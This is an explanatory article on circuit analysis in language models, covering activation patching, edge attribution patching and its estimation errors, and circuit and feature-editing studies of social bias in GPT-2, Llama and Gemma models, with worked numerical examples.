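# Circuit analysis of bias, cognitive abilities and multi-step reasoning in language models

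## What a circuit is and how swapping activations finds one

Researchers use circuit analysis to try to find which internal parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour, and how those parts act on one another. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research that examines the computation inside a network as well as its output. Researchers study this computation because engineers don't fully understand their own systems. As Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, people design how a model learns but not what it ends up learning.

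In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues proposed treating image-recognition networks as understandable features joined by understandable algorithms, and they called the joined features "circuits". Researchers then applied the idea to language models, starting with small skills such as repeating an earlier phrase or choosing the right name to finish a sentence.

### From prompt to prediction

A language model predicts what comes next in a text. Almost all current ones are transformers, and the easiest way to see how a transformer works is to follow one prompt through it. A good example is "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", because a sensible continuation has to be a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran 10,000 such sentences through GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. Much early circuit work used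 this model because it is tiny by current standards.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 cuts "1732" into "17" and "32", so the prompt stops halfway through a year and the model has to supply the second half. The researchers left out round years such as 1700, which GPT-2 treats as one token. Each token then becomes a vector, here a list of 768 numbers. That vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, the stream is the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Circuit analysis is workable because a component's input is a sum, so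 a researcher can swap one term and leave the others alone.

Each layer adds to the stream in two stages. The attention heads come first, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head copies information from earlier token positions to the current one, and Elhage and colleagues showed that its work splits cleanly into two questions: which positions it draws on, and what it copies from them. In symbols, a head adds to position *i* the vector

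Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position *j*. The weights Aᵢⱼ settle which positions count. The model gets them by matching a "query" vector from the current position against a "key" vector from each position up to that point. The learned matrices W_V and W_O settle what the head reads from a position and writes to its destination. In the war prompt, a head at the final position might put most of its weight on "32" and copy across something that represents that number.

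The MLP comes next and processes each token position separately, with 3,072 neurons per layer in this model. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the stream, passes it through a nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed pattern back to the stream in proportion to the result. An MLP cannot read from other positions, so at the end of the war prompt it can use "32" only after an attention head has brought it there.

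After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's stream by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives each vocabulary item a logit, a score that is then converted into the probability that the item comes next. For the war prompt, GPT-2 small puts little probability on 32 and below and much more on 33 and above, with a sharp break between them. The probabilities tail off again after 15 or 20 years, likely because wars in the training text seldom ran longer. Hanna and colleagues summarised this pattern as the probability difference, which is the total probability on years after the start year minus the total probability on the other years. It ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7%.

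### Why single neurons are awkward units

Studying a language model by finding what makes each neuron fire often works poorly, because many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron might respond to both academic citations and Korean text.

The usual explanation is superposition, which Barez and colleagues list among the field's core hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues noted that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about 100 times as many neurons as there are dimensions to carry their output. The hypothesis is that a network works within this limit by representing each concept as a direction in the vector space and letting the directions overlap. The overlap does little harm as long as few concepts are active at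 once.

For example, a model could represent three concepts in two dimensions with the directions A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. When only A is active, a reading along A gives 1 and readings along B and C give −0.5. A unit that sets negative readings to zero removes this interference. But when A and B are both active, each reads only 0.5, so the scheme works less well for concepts that occur together. The first coordinate is the polysemantic neuron, because its value changes when any of the three concepts is active.

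If this is right, the natural unit is the direction rather than the neuron. Researchers call such a unit a feature. Features are learned, are active on few inputs, and often match a concept a person can name. Finding them takes extra training, for example of transcoders, which are used to build attribution graphs. Patching studies mostly skip this training and work with whole heads and MLPs, which are already part of the architecture.

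### What counts as a circuit

A transformer's computation forms a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLPs and the logits. An edge runs from each node to every node downstream, because everything a component writes stays in the residual stream for later components to read. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many because each head has separate inputs for its query, key and value, and every upstream node has an edge to all three.

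A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce a behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* defines it more strictly, as the minimal subgraph that behaves like the full model on the task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, require only a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, though they also found that quite different subgraphs can do the same job. The looser definition is closer to practice, because researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest possible circuit, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*.

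Circuit faithfulness is how well a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov compute it as

(m − b′) / (b − b′)

where *b* is the full model's score on normal prompts, *b′* its score on altered prompts that should elicit a different answer, and *m* the score when only the circuit gets normal input. A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model working from the altered prompts.

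### Readable, necessary, sufficient

The evidence for claims about what happens inside a model varies widely in strength. The weakest kind comes from reading information out of activations, either by training a small classifier, called a probe, on a layer's activations or by plotting them and looking for a pattern. Success shows that the information is present and correlates with something of interest, but not that the model uses it.

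The greater-than study shows that a model may not depend much on a representation that seems to explain its ability. When Hanna, Liu and Variengien plotted the input to MLP 8 in two dimensions, the start years appeared in clockwise order. But removing those dimensions barely changed the model's performance, and erasing all linearly readable start-year information from the outputs of the attention heads only lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

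To show that a component is necessary for a behaviour, a researcher has to disturb it and see the behaviour break. The bluntest method is ablation, which removes the component's contribution by setting it to zero, to an average or to a corrupted value. Zero is risky because the component may never output zero in normal operation, and the model can then fail for reasons unrelated to the task. To show that a set of components is sufficient, the researcher disturbs everything else and checks that the behaviour survives.

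Neither result implies the other. Heimersheim and Nanda make the point with a component C that depends on two others, A and B.

| | Disturb A alone in a normal run | Restore A alone in a disturbed run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | Behaviour breaks | Nothing changes |
| C needs either A or B | Nothing changes | Behaviour returns |

Someone who ran only one of these experiments would miss A half the time. The problem in the "either" row occurs in real transformers, because some have backup heads that normally don't contribute to a task but take over when a main head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. The main head then looks about a third as important as it is, although it can usually still be detected.

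Restoring activations can also mislead. A late component's activation, saved from a normal run, already reflects everything earlier that fed into it. Restoring it can therefore bring back the whole behaviour without showing where in the network the computation happened.

These interventions are a form of causal mediation analysis, a statistical method older than language models that measures how much of a cause's effect on an outcome passes through a particular intermediate variable. To measure the indirect effect, researchers hold the cause at its original value and give the intermediate variable the value it would have had under a different cause. To measure the direct effect, they change the cause and hold the intermediate variable fixed. In a language model, the cause is the prompt, the intermediate variable is a component's activation, and the outcome is a score computed from the logits.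 Models are easier to study this way than people because a researcher can run the same model on the same prompt twice and change exactly one internal value. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) trace the approach through Judea Pearl's work of 2001 and a 2020 study of gender bias by Jesse Vig and colleagues.

### Activation patching on the greater-than task

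Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with the one from another prompt and measuring the change in output. It needs a clean prompt, which produces the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is nearly identical but should produce something else. For greater-than, Hanna, Liu and Variengien changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. The procedure for testing one component, say MLP 10, then goes like this:

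1. Run the model on the clean prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", and record the probability difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt, with 1701 in place of 1732, and save MLP 10's output.
3. Run the clean prompt again. When the computation reaches MLP 10, overwrite its output with the saved one and let the rest of the run continue.
4. Compare the new probability difference with the one from step 1.

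The corrupted prompt uses 01 as the start year because nearly every two-digit year is later than 01. A component working from that prompt therefore makes years like 15 and 20 more likely, and these are wrong answers for 1732. If the score falls when a component's activations are swapped, that component was carrying information about the start year. The test is then repeated for every other component.

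"Noising" copies corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the clean activations are necessary for the behaviour. "Denoising" copies clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether they are sufficient to restore it.

Ordinary patching can show that a component matters without isolating the connections that make up a circuit. Overwriting MLP 10's output also changes what MLP 11 receives, so the measured effect combines MLP 10's direct effect on the logits with its effect through MLP 11. Path patching confines the change to a chosen route. For example, the logits can receive the corrupted version of MLP 10's output while MLP 11 still receives the normal one. The greater-than study used path patching to work backwards from the answer.

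They first tested the direct routes to the logits from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs, using 490 prompts. MLPs 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 mattered most. MLPs cannot retrieve the start year on their own, so the next step was to find which components fed into these MLPs. The later MLPs depended heavily on the earlier ones. MLP 9 also depended on the layer 9 head, and MLP 8 depended on six heads in layers 5 to 8.

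To learn what these parts did, the researchers checked which positions the heads drew on and multiplied each component's output by the unembedding matrix, which shows the tokens that output would favour. At the final position, the heads drew on the last two digits of the start year and favoured that same number, so given 1732 they favoured "32". MLPs 9 and 10 favoured the years above it, and MLP 11 favoured roughly the next fifty. The heads therefore pass on the number, and the MLPs use it to favour larger ones. Within MLP 10, the comparison is spread across neurons. No single neuron could compute it, because a neuron can only scale one fixed output pattern up or down, and the correct pattern differs for each start year. The ten most important neurons added together give a rough version.

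Path patching also separated direct from indirect effects. Corrupting MLP 8's direct route to the logits reduced performance by 14%, and corrupting its routes through later MLPs reduced it by 39%. For MLP 10, the direct effect was larger, at 56% compared with 16% for the indirect effect.

The two most important tests checked whether the circuit was sufficient and necessary. To test sufficiency, the researchers fed the model corrupted prompts everywhere except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was 72.7%, about nine-tenths of the full model's. When they instead corrupted only the circuit to test necessity, the score dropped to −36.6%, meaning that the model now preferred wrong years. These results are strong evidence for a circuit of four MLPs and seven heads, but they don't fully explain how the model gets from text to answer, because the tested version takes the heads'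 inputs as given and leaves out the early layers that produce them.

Hanna and colleagues also tested the circuit on other tasks. With everything outside the original circuit ablated, GPT-2 recovered 88.9% of its performance on sentences about price ranges, but only 67.8% on bare lists of rising years. Adding MLP 7 and two more heads to the circuit raised the second figure to 90.3%. GPT-2 also uses the same components on some prompts where they produce the wrong answer. A sentence of the form "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17" should end with an earlier year, but GPT-2 gives a later one. The researchers did not determine whether the MLPs represent anything like a concept of number or just a memorised list of later years for each start year, though they suspected something in between.

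### Scoring every connection at once

This took a lot of manual work, and the computation required grows quickly with model size. Testing 32,491 edges one by one takes 32,491 runs of the model per prompt. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues published ACDC, an algorithm that automates the procedure. It works through the graph and deletes each edge whose patching makes little difference, but it still needs a new run for every test.

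Edge attribution patching (EAP) replaces those runs with an estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) introduced it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, building on a suggestion by Neel Nanda.

Consider an edge from a sending component *u* to a receiving component *v*. The input to *v* is the sum of all upstream outputs, so patching this one edge shifts that input by (u_corrupted − u_clean) and leaves the other terms as they were. Now treat the metric L as a function of *v*'s input and keep only the first-order term of its Taylor series, which amounts to pretending that the function is a straight line near the clean run:

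L(patched) ≈ L(clean) + g · (u_corrupted − u_clean)

Here *g* is the gradient of L at *v*'s input, the rate at which the metric changes as each coordinate of that input changes. Moving L(clean) to the other side and ignoring the sign gives the score, in the form that Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, use:

score(u → v) = | g · (u_clean − u_corrupted) |

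Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with a gradient of (0.5, −0.2) at the receiver and a clean-minus-corrupted difference of (1.2, −1.0) at the sender. The score is |0.5 × 1.2 + (−0.2) × (−1.0)| = 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, so patching that edge should lower the metric by about 0.8. A second edge, from the same sender to a receiver whose gradient is (0.5, 0.6), scores |0.6 − 0.6| = 0. The sender's output changes by the same amount, but the metric is not sensitive to that change at the second receiver. An edge scores high only when the sender's output differs between the prompts in a direction that affects the metric through the receiver.

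This method saves a great deal of computation. One clean and one corrupted run give the differences for every sender, and a single backward pass gives the gradients for every receiver. Each edge's score is then the product of a difference and a gradient. The researcher ranks the edges by score and keeps the top few dozen or few hundred.

Syed and colleagues tested EAP on three tasks whose circuits had already been worked out by hand. It recovered the circuits better than ACDC on two tasks and worse on the third, even though its scores were poor estimates of real patching effects. On a Python documentation completion task, the scores correlated only weakly with those effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. EAP scores seem accurate enough to rank edges but not to measure the size of their effects.

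The straight-line assumption fails worst where the metric is flat. Suppose the metric rises from 0 to 1 as an activation increases from 0, then stays level. The activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Actually patching it would move the metric from 1 to 0, a large effect. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP estimates the effect as 0 × 3 = 0 and discards the edge.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov's remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input. In the flat example, five evenly spaced points are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 1 at the first and 0 at the other four, so the average is 0.2 and the estimate is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. The true answer is 1, and more points would bring the estimate closer, but 0.6 is large enough that the edge isn't missed. In a real model, the method blends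 the two prompts' token vectors, since no sentence lies halfway between them. Five points were enough in practice.

EAP-IG's gains over plain EAP were uneven across the six tasks tested on GPT-2 small. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP missed the edge from the input to the first MLP. On greater-than, the two methods differed by only about 0.1 in faithfulness. On choosing the right name to end a sentence, both levelled off near 0.6 with the standard metric, while real patching passed 0.8. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the few most important edges correctly, as its estimates are not always closer to real patching effects than EAP's.

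*AtP* (2024), by János Kramár and colleagues, identifies two other causes of error that can hide important components: attention weights so close to 0 or 1 that the gradient almost vanishes, and positive and negative effects that cancel out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the main source of error is how the network downstream of the patched component responds to the change. The curvature of the network as a whole was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated, which explains why earlier fixes aimed at the component had limited success.

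Their fix adds the next term of the Taylor series, ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The size of this term relative to the first-order estimate shows how far the estimate can be trusted. If an edge has a first-order estimate of 0.8 and a second-order term of −0.4, the ratio is 0.5 and the corrected estimate is 0.4. When the ratio is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. A researcher can screen every edge with little compute and correct only those with a high ratio. On Llama-3.1-8B, a model about sixty times the size of GPT-2 small, a five-step version cut the error by up to 82%. The five-step version would also help in the flat example, where a single correction at the clean point would fail because a flat line has no curvature.

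### The corrupted prompt and the metric decide what turns up

Even with perfect estimates, patching finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that deal with the landmark, while using an Italian translation identifies the ones that track language. Similarly, in the greater-than task, the 1701 prompt has the same noun, century and sentence frame as the original, so the resulting circuit leaves out whatever makes GPT-2 produce a year at all.

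Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices matter. One of their tasks uses sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads in GPT-2 small are known to copy the right name to the output. Patching missed most of these heads when the researchers corrupted the second "John", but almost every variant of patching found all three when they corrupted the two earlier names.

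Zhang and Nanda also compared swapping a word for a similar one with adding random noise to the word's vector. In a factual-recall task on a larger GPT-2, noise made the middle MLP layers look two to five times as important at their peak as word swaps did. Noise has the drawback of putting the model in a state that training did not prepare it for. The three name-copying heads gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name on clean prompts, but under noise they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps wherever a suitable word exists.

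The choice of metric has just as much influence. Components add to logits, and converting logits to probabilities distorts their contributions. Adding 2 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 7.4, which raises a probability of 0.1% to 0.7%, but a probability of 27% to 73%. A metric based on probability would make the same contribution look trivial in the first case and decisive in the second.

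Measuring probability can also miss components that make the right answer less likely, such as one head in layer 11 of GPT-2 small. In Zhang and Nanda's word-swap experiment, the right name had a probability of only 3% on the corrupted prompt, so the head could barely lower it further, and the probability metric missed the head. The logit difference, which is the right answer's logit minus the wrong one's, detected it. Both guides prefer this metric, but it can also mislead. The corrupted prompt favours the wrong answer, so a patch that simply damages the model lowers that answer's logit and can look like a recovery.

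For social bias, no choice of corruption or metric is obviously correct. Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025), in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, started from "Afghan people are so" and tried replacing the nationality with either the meaningless "Abc" or "Emirati", for which they had seen no bias in the models' output. The first comparison picks up whatever responds to the presence of any nationality, while the second is closer to what distinguishes one nationality from another. They also had two metrics, the probability of positive words minus that of negative words, and the probability of positive words alone. Prama and colleagues had similar options in their study of "us versus them" bias and found that how faithfully circuits of the same size reproduced the bias depended on the combination of corruption and metric. Two teams could therefore report different circuits for what they both call bias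 without either having made a mistake.

Patching also requires the two prompts to line up token by token. This is easy with a fixed template but, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes, much harder with natural text or behaviour that takes several steps. Matched pairs are usually possible in studies of social bias, false beliefs and working memory, and most of these studies use patching, as do controlled tests of two-step recall. For planning and longer reasoning, where a matched prompt may not exist, researchers more often use attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt.

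## Patching and editing studies of social bias

Social bias is harder to study with patching than the greater-than task because there is no correct answer to measure against. Researchers have to choose a metric for bias, and in circuit studies they usually compute it from the model's next-token probabilities on matched prompts.

### What a bias score measures

Chandna and colleagues built their score from sentences like "Afghan people are so", one for each of 224 nationalities. They added each of the model's ten most likely next tokens to the sentence and ran a separate sentiment classifier on each completed sentence. One version of the score subtracts the total probability of the negative completions from that of the positive ones. If a model puts 0.30 on words like "kind" and 0.45 on words like "poor", it scores −0.15. For gender, they put 320 professions into sentences such as "The doctor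 did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and used an existing word list to sort the predictions into male, female and neutral.

A score like this describes how a model finishes one sentence, not whether it treats groups differently. Llama-2, a 2023 model from Meta, finished the sentence positively for 216 of the 224 nationalities. Chandna and colleagues called this positive bias and looked for its circuit, but a model that was equally positive about every nationality would score just as high. Only the corrupted prompt introduces a comparison between groups, because EAP scores an edge by what changes when "Abc" or "Emirati" replaces "Afghan".

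A better output score also doesn't guarantee that a model encodes less gender information. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, applied several debiasing methods to BERT-type models, an older family that encodes text instead of generating it. The methods sometimes reduced bias in the output while making gender easier to read from the activations.

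Short test sentences can also miss bias that appears in realistic use. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates and changed the name on each résumé to signal race and gender. With a short prompt that warned against discrimination, interview rates for Black and White candidates differed by less than 2% in all four open models. When the researchers kept the warning but added a company's name, location and a description of its culture, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2% to 11%. Whenever such gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, which is not the direction stereotypes would suggest.

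### Tracing bias to edges

Work on the internal causes of bias started with gender. Jesse Vig and colleagues' 2020 study traced GPT-2's gender bias to a small subset of neurons and attention heads. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes later studies that also traced gender bias to small parts of the model, such as a few attention heads in late layers. According to the survey, the causes of other demographic and cultural biases are often more spread out.

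Chandna and colleagues used EAP to study gender and nationality bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2. The important edges clustered in layers 2 to 6 in GPT-2 Small, mainly in layers 9, 10, 20, 34 and 35 in GPT-2 Large, and in layers 0 to 11, 30 and 31 in Llama-2, which are almost half of that model's 32 layers. Lowering the score by 90% required ablating about 40% of the top edges in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 and 60% in GPT-2 Large. These proportions seem too large to describe as "a few edges".

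The highest-ranked edges were not very specific to bias either. For nationality prompts in both GPT-2 models, the top edge ran from the last MLP to the logits. For gender prompts in GPT-2 Small, it ran from the input to the first MLP. Almost any prediction uses these edges, and Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov found that the same input edge also mattered for subject–verb agreement when they tested EAP.

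Small changes in wording could produce a different circuit. Adding "As expected," before "Afghan people are so" barely affects the meaning, but the two versions shared very few of their top edges. Circuits for gender prompts varied less, and sentences about a doctor's mistake and a doctor's miracle shared many top edges even though they describe opposite events. This fits the survey's contrast between gender and other biases. Nationality and gender shared almost no top edges.

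Prama and colleagues ran a similar study on "us versus them" bias, the tendency to continue sentences about "we" more positively than sentences about "they". They tested the two GPT-2 models, Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. Their 660 prompts put 165 identities into four sentence frames, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so" and "Consider yourself liberals. We deserve". The identities came from 16 domains, including politics, religion, sport and health. They scored the predictions with LabMT, a list of 10,219 English words with happiness ratings from 1 to 9. They counted words above 6 as positive and words below 4 as negative, and ignored the rest.

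They tried two corruptions, one replacing the identity with "abc" and the other replacing "we" and "us" with "they" and "them". They chose "abc" as their standard because its circuits usually came closer to the full model's score. But both prompts in an "abc" pair have the same pronoun, so this setting finds edges that respond to the identity and does not directly test the difference between "us" and "them".

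The researchers tested how concentrated the bias was by ablating all but the 30 highest-scoring edges and measuring how far the score moved from the full model's. If those 30 edges accounted for all of the bias, the score would not change.

| Model | Ingroup score, full model | Gap with 30 edges | Outgroup score, full model | Gap with 30 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.277 | 0.168 (61%) | 0.293 | 0.203 (69%) |
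| GPT-2 Large | 0.250 | 0.214 (86%) | 0.289 | 0.220 (76%) |
| Llama-2 7B | 0.175 | 0.142 (81%) | 0.246 | 0.209 (85%) |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.233 | 0.150 (64%) | 0.267 | 0.190 (71%) |

Prama and colleagues conclude that these circuits recover a substantial portion of the bias. The percentages give each gap as a share of the full model's score, so the circuits recover only 14% to 39% of it, which suggests that most of the bias is missing. The greater-than circuit, by comparison, kept about nine-tenths of GPT-2's performance. Still, recovering even that much with 30 edges shows that the bias is somewhat concentrated, since 30 edges are about one in 1,100 of those in GPT-2 Small and one in 18,000 of those in the Llama models.

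The full-model scores are puzzling. Prama and colleagues treat a lower outgroup score as a sign of more negative continuations, so the outgroup scores should be lower than the ingroup scores, but they are higher in all four models. The expected asymmetry does appear in longer text. When each model wrote 30-token continuations of 75 matched pairs of prompts, average sentiment was higher for the ingroup versions in every model, by 0.057 to 0.108. These differences are modest, given standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.15 within each group.

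In the same study, patching the 5% of edges with the highest EAP scores reduced the measured bias by 5.7% in GPT-2 Small and 35.5% in Llama-3. The study's ablation curves show a drop of at least 90% in both models after removing these edges, but the curves plot the total EAP score, which is bound to fall without the highest-scoring edges. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that bias is more concentrated in these edges.

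The two EAP studies also locate bias in different layers of the same models. Prama and colleagues found that important edges peaked around layers 8 and 9 in GPT-2 Small and lay mostly between layers 16 and 23 in Llama-2. The layers that Chandna and colleagues identified in Llama-2 do not overlap with that range. Different biases, prompts and metrics could explain the disagreement, but in that case neither result shows where bias in general is located.

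### Fine-tuning changes the edges, with or without a change in bias

Neither study found the pattern expected if a fixed set of edges were responsible for a bias, namely that debiasing changes those edges and unrelated training leaves them mostly alone. Chandna and colleagues trained one copy of each model on positive statements about every nationality and another on Shakespeare. The important edges changed noticeably in both copies, although the Shakespeare training left the bias as it was.

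Prama and colleagues compared the top 300 edges before and after fine-tuning. They debiased the models with instruction training and Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. In GPT-2 Small, 98% of the top edges stayed the same after debiasing. In Llama-3, none of the top ingroup edges remained, though 84% of the edges remained in the circuit for ingroup and outgroup prompts combined. Training on Shakespeare sometimes changed the top edges just as much. Llama-2 kept only 2% of its ingroup edges and GPT-2 Large only 10% of its outgroup edges, while GPT-2 Small kept around 90% of both.

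The amount of change in the edges is therefore a poor indicator of whether the bias has changed. One explanation is that a model has several routes to the same biased output, and training shifts their relative importance. This is plausible because Makou, Niu and colleagues found that quite different subgraphs can perform the same function.

Ingroup and outgroup prompts still shared 76% of their top 300 edges in GPT-2 Small, 69% in GPT-2 Large, 51% in Llama-2 and 33% in Llama-3. Two random sets of 300 edges would share less than 1% in any of these models.

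### What cutting the edges does to the model

Both teams also replaced the activations on the top edges with corrupted ones and tested how this affected the model's other abilities. Chandna and colleagues did this for 400 edges in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 in Llama-2. They used CoLA, which involves judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and CoNLL-2003, which involves identifying names of people, places and organisations.

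The results varied widely. With "Afghan people are so" in GPT-2 Small, bias fell by 36%, but the CoLA score fell by 23% and the CoNLL score by 20%. With the "As expected" version in Llama-2, bias fell by 35% and neither test score changed by more than 0.01%. In GPT-2 Large, bias on the plain sentence rose by 9%.

The rise may occur because EAP ranks edges by the absolute size of their effect, so the top of the list can include edges that reduce the bias as well as edges that increase it. *Fairness Pruning* (2026) reports a similar problem with neurons chosen by an unsigned score. The effect on bias changed direction as the researchers zeroed more of them.

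To make the losses easier to interpret, Prama and colleagues also patched an equal number of randomly chosen active edges as a control. Besides CoLA, they used HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The results below are for the top 1% of edges, with the random control after each slash.

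| Model | Fall in bias | Fall in CoLA | Fall in HellaSwag | Rise in WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.2% / 1.6% | 9.3% / 13.0% | 7.0% / 5.5% | 440 / 1,576,099 |
| GPT-2 Large | 14.8% / 5.7% | 12.3% / 15.8% | 23.7% / 29.0% | 2,020 / 1,536,265 |
| Llama-2 7B | 26.4% / 6.3% | 18.2% / 16.4% | 64.2% / 65.6% | 6,256 / 8,023 |
| Llama-3 8B | 35.6% / 9.9% | 20.7% / 19.0% | 54.0% / 50.4% | 101,349 / 303,301 |

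Patching the top edges reduced bias two to four times as much as patching random ones, so EAP does find edges with an unusual influence on the score. Prama and colleagues also conclude that the bias is entangled with general language ability, because performance on all three tests got worse. The control weakens that conclusion, since patching random edges hurt performance about as much on CoLA and HellaSwag, and more on WikiText-2 in every comparison. If bias edges were especially important for general ability, patching them should have hurt performance more than patching random edges.

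The damage also casts doubt on the fall in bias. A model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257, so a rise of 1.5 million means that the model typically gives the correct token a much lower probability than uniform guessing would. Even a rise of 6,256 leaves the model barely able to predict text. Its bias score might fall simply because it no longer predicts sensible words, positive or negative. Prama and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and present the patching as a diagnostic test, not a way to debias a model.

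### Editing features

Cutting an edge removes everything one component sends to another, including information unrelated to bias. Editing individual features is more selective because it leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In 2024 Samuel Marks and colleagues built circuits from features instead of whole heads and MLPs. They obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In one demonstration, a classifier had learned to identify professions from biographies in which gender and profession always went together. The researchers inspected the features in the classifier's circuit and ablated those they judged to be related to gender. The classifier then relied more on information about the person's work.

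Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, asked whether such edits can remove stereotypes without removing legitimate knowledge about demographics. They had Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model from Google, label lists of names and professions by race or gender. Each name had a correct label in their data. For professions, they measured bias by how far the model's labels were from an even split.

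They then zeroed the 100 features in each layer with the largest estimated effect on the name labels. For race, this reduced bias about professions by 34% and accuracy on names by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by only 6%, and accuracy rose by 0.8%. Many of the features responded to formal or technical language rather than directly to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model uses such language as a proxy for competence, which it in turn uses as a proxy for particular groups.

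These results depended heavily on how the researchers chose the features. Zeroing features that merely correlated with the race labels for professions lowered name accuracy by 14.5% but hardly reduced bias. Zeroing only the features that both selection methods had picked could increase racial bias by more than 95%.

Even the more successful edits had uneven effects. The race edit reduced bias for engineers and developers but increased it for janitors and carpenters. When the researchers applied the same method to the education level that each profession needs, the bias score rose by 75.5% because the model began answering "Bachelor's" far too often. This score compares the model's answers with US labour statistics, so the rise is better understood as lost knowledge than as new prejudice. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) also warns that reducing one bias can make others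 worse.

### Editing directions

Karvonen and Marks got better results in hiring decisions with an edit that needs neither a circuit nor a sparse autoencoder. For each layer, they averaged the model's activations on prompts about White people and on prompts about Black people, and took the difference. They then divided each coordinate by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. This gave a direction *u* for race, and they found one for gender in the same way. At every token and in every layer, they changed the activation *v* to

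v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v · u is the activation's position along the direction and *b* is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. Suppose those averages are 3 and 1, so that *b* is 2. An activation at 2.8 moves to 2, and so does an activation at 1.1. The edit removes the difference along this direction and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged.

Moving activations to the midpoint avoids the usual risk of zero ablation. Setting the position to zero worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

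With the midpoint edit, racial and gender gaps in interview rates were usually below 1% and always below 2.5%. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell by 0.1 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 in Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. On prompts that had shown no bias before the edit, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%.

The edit also worked on real résumés, although Karvonen and Marks had derived its directions from short, synthetic scenarios. In one test, they removed explicit signs of race but mentioned membership of an alumni network at either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a predominantly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. The reduction suggests that race accounts for much of the effect, although college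 names could also signal other things.

This kind of edit has worked less well on other biases. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested steering on six models that tended to continue African American English in standard English. Steering largely preserved fluency and reduced the measured bias by 7% to 21%, compared with 3% to 10% for LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. But the models still often switched to standard English. *It's How You Ask* (2026) tried steering Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct between styles of language associated with women and men. The text stayed coherent only within a narrow range of settings. The researchers attribute this to overlap between these styles and features the model needs for coherent writing.

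### Neurons and features in newer models

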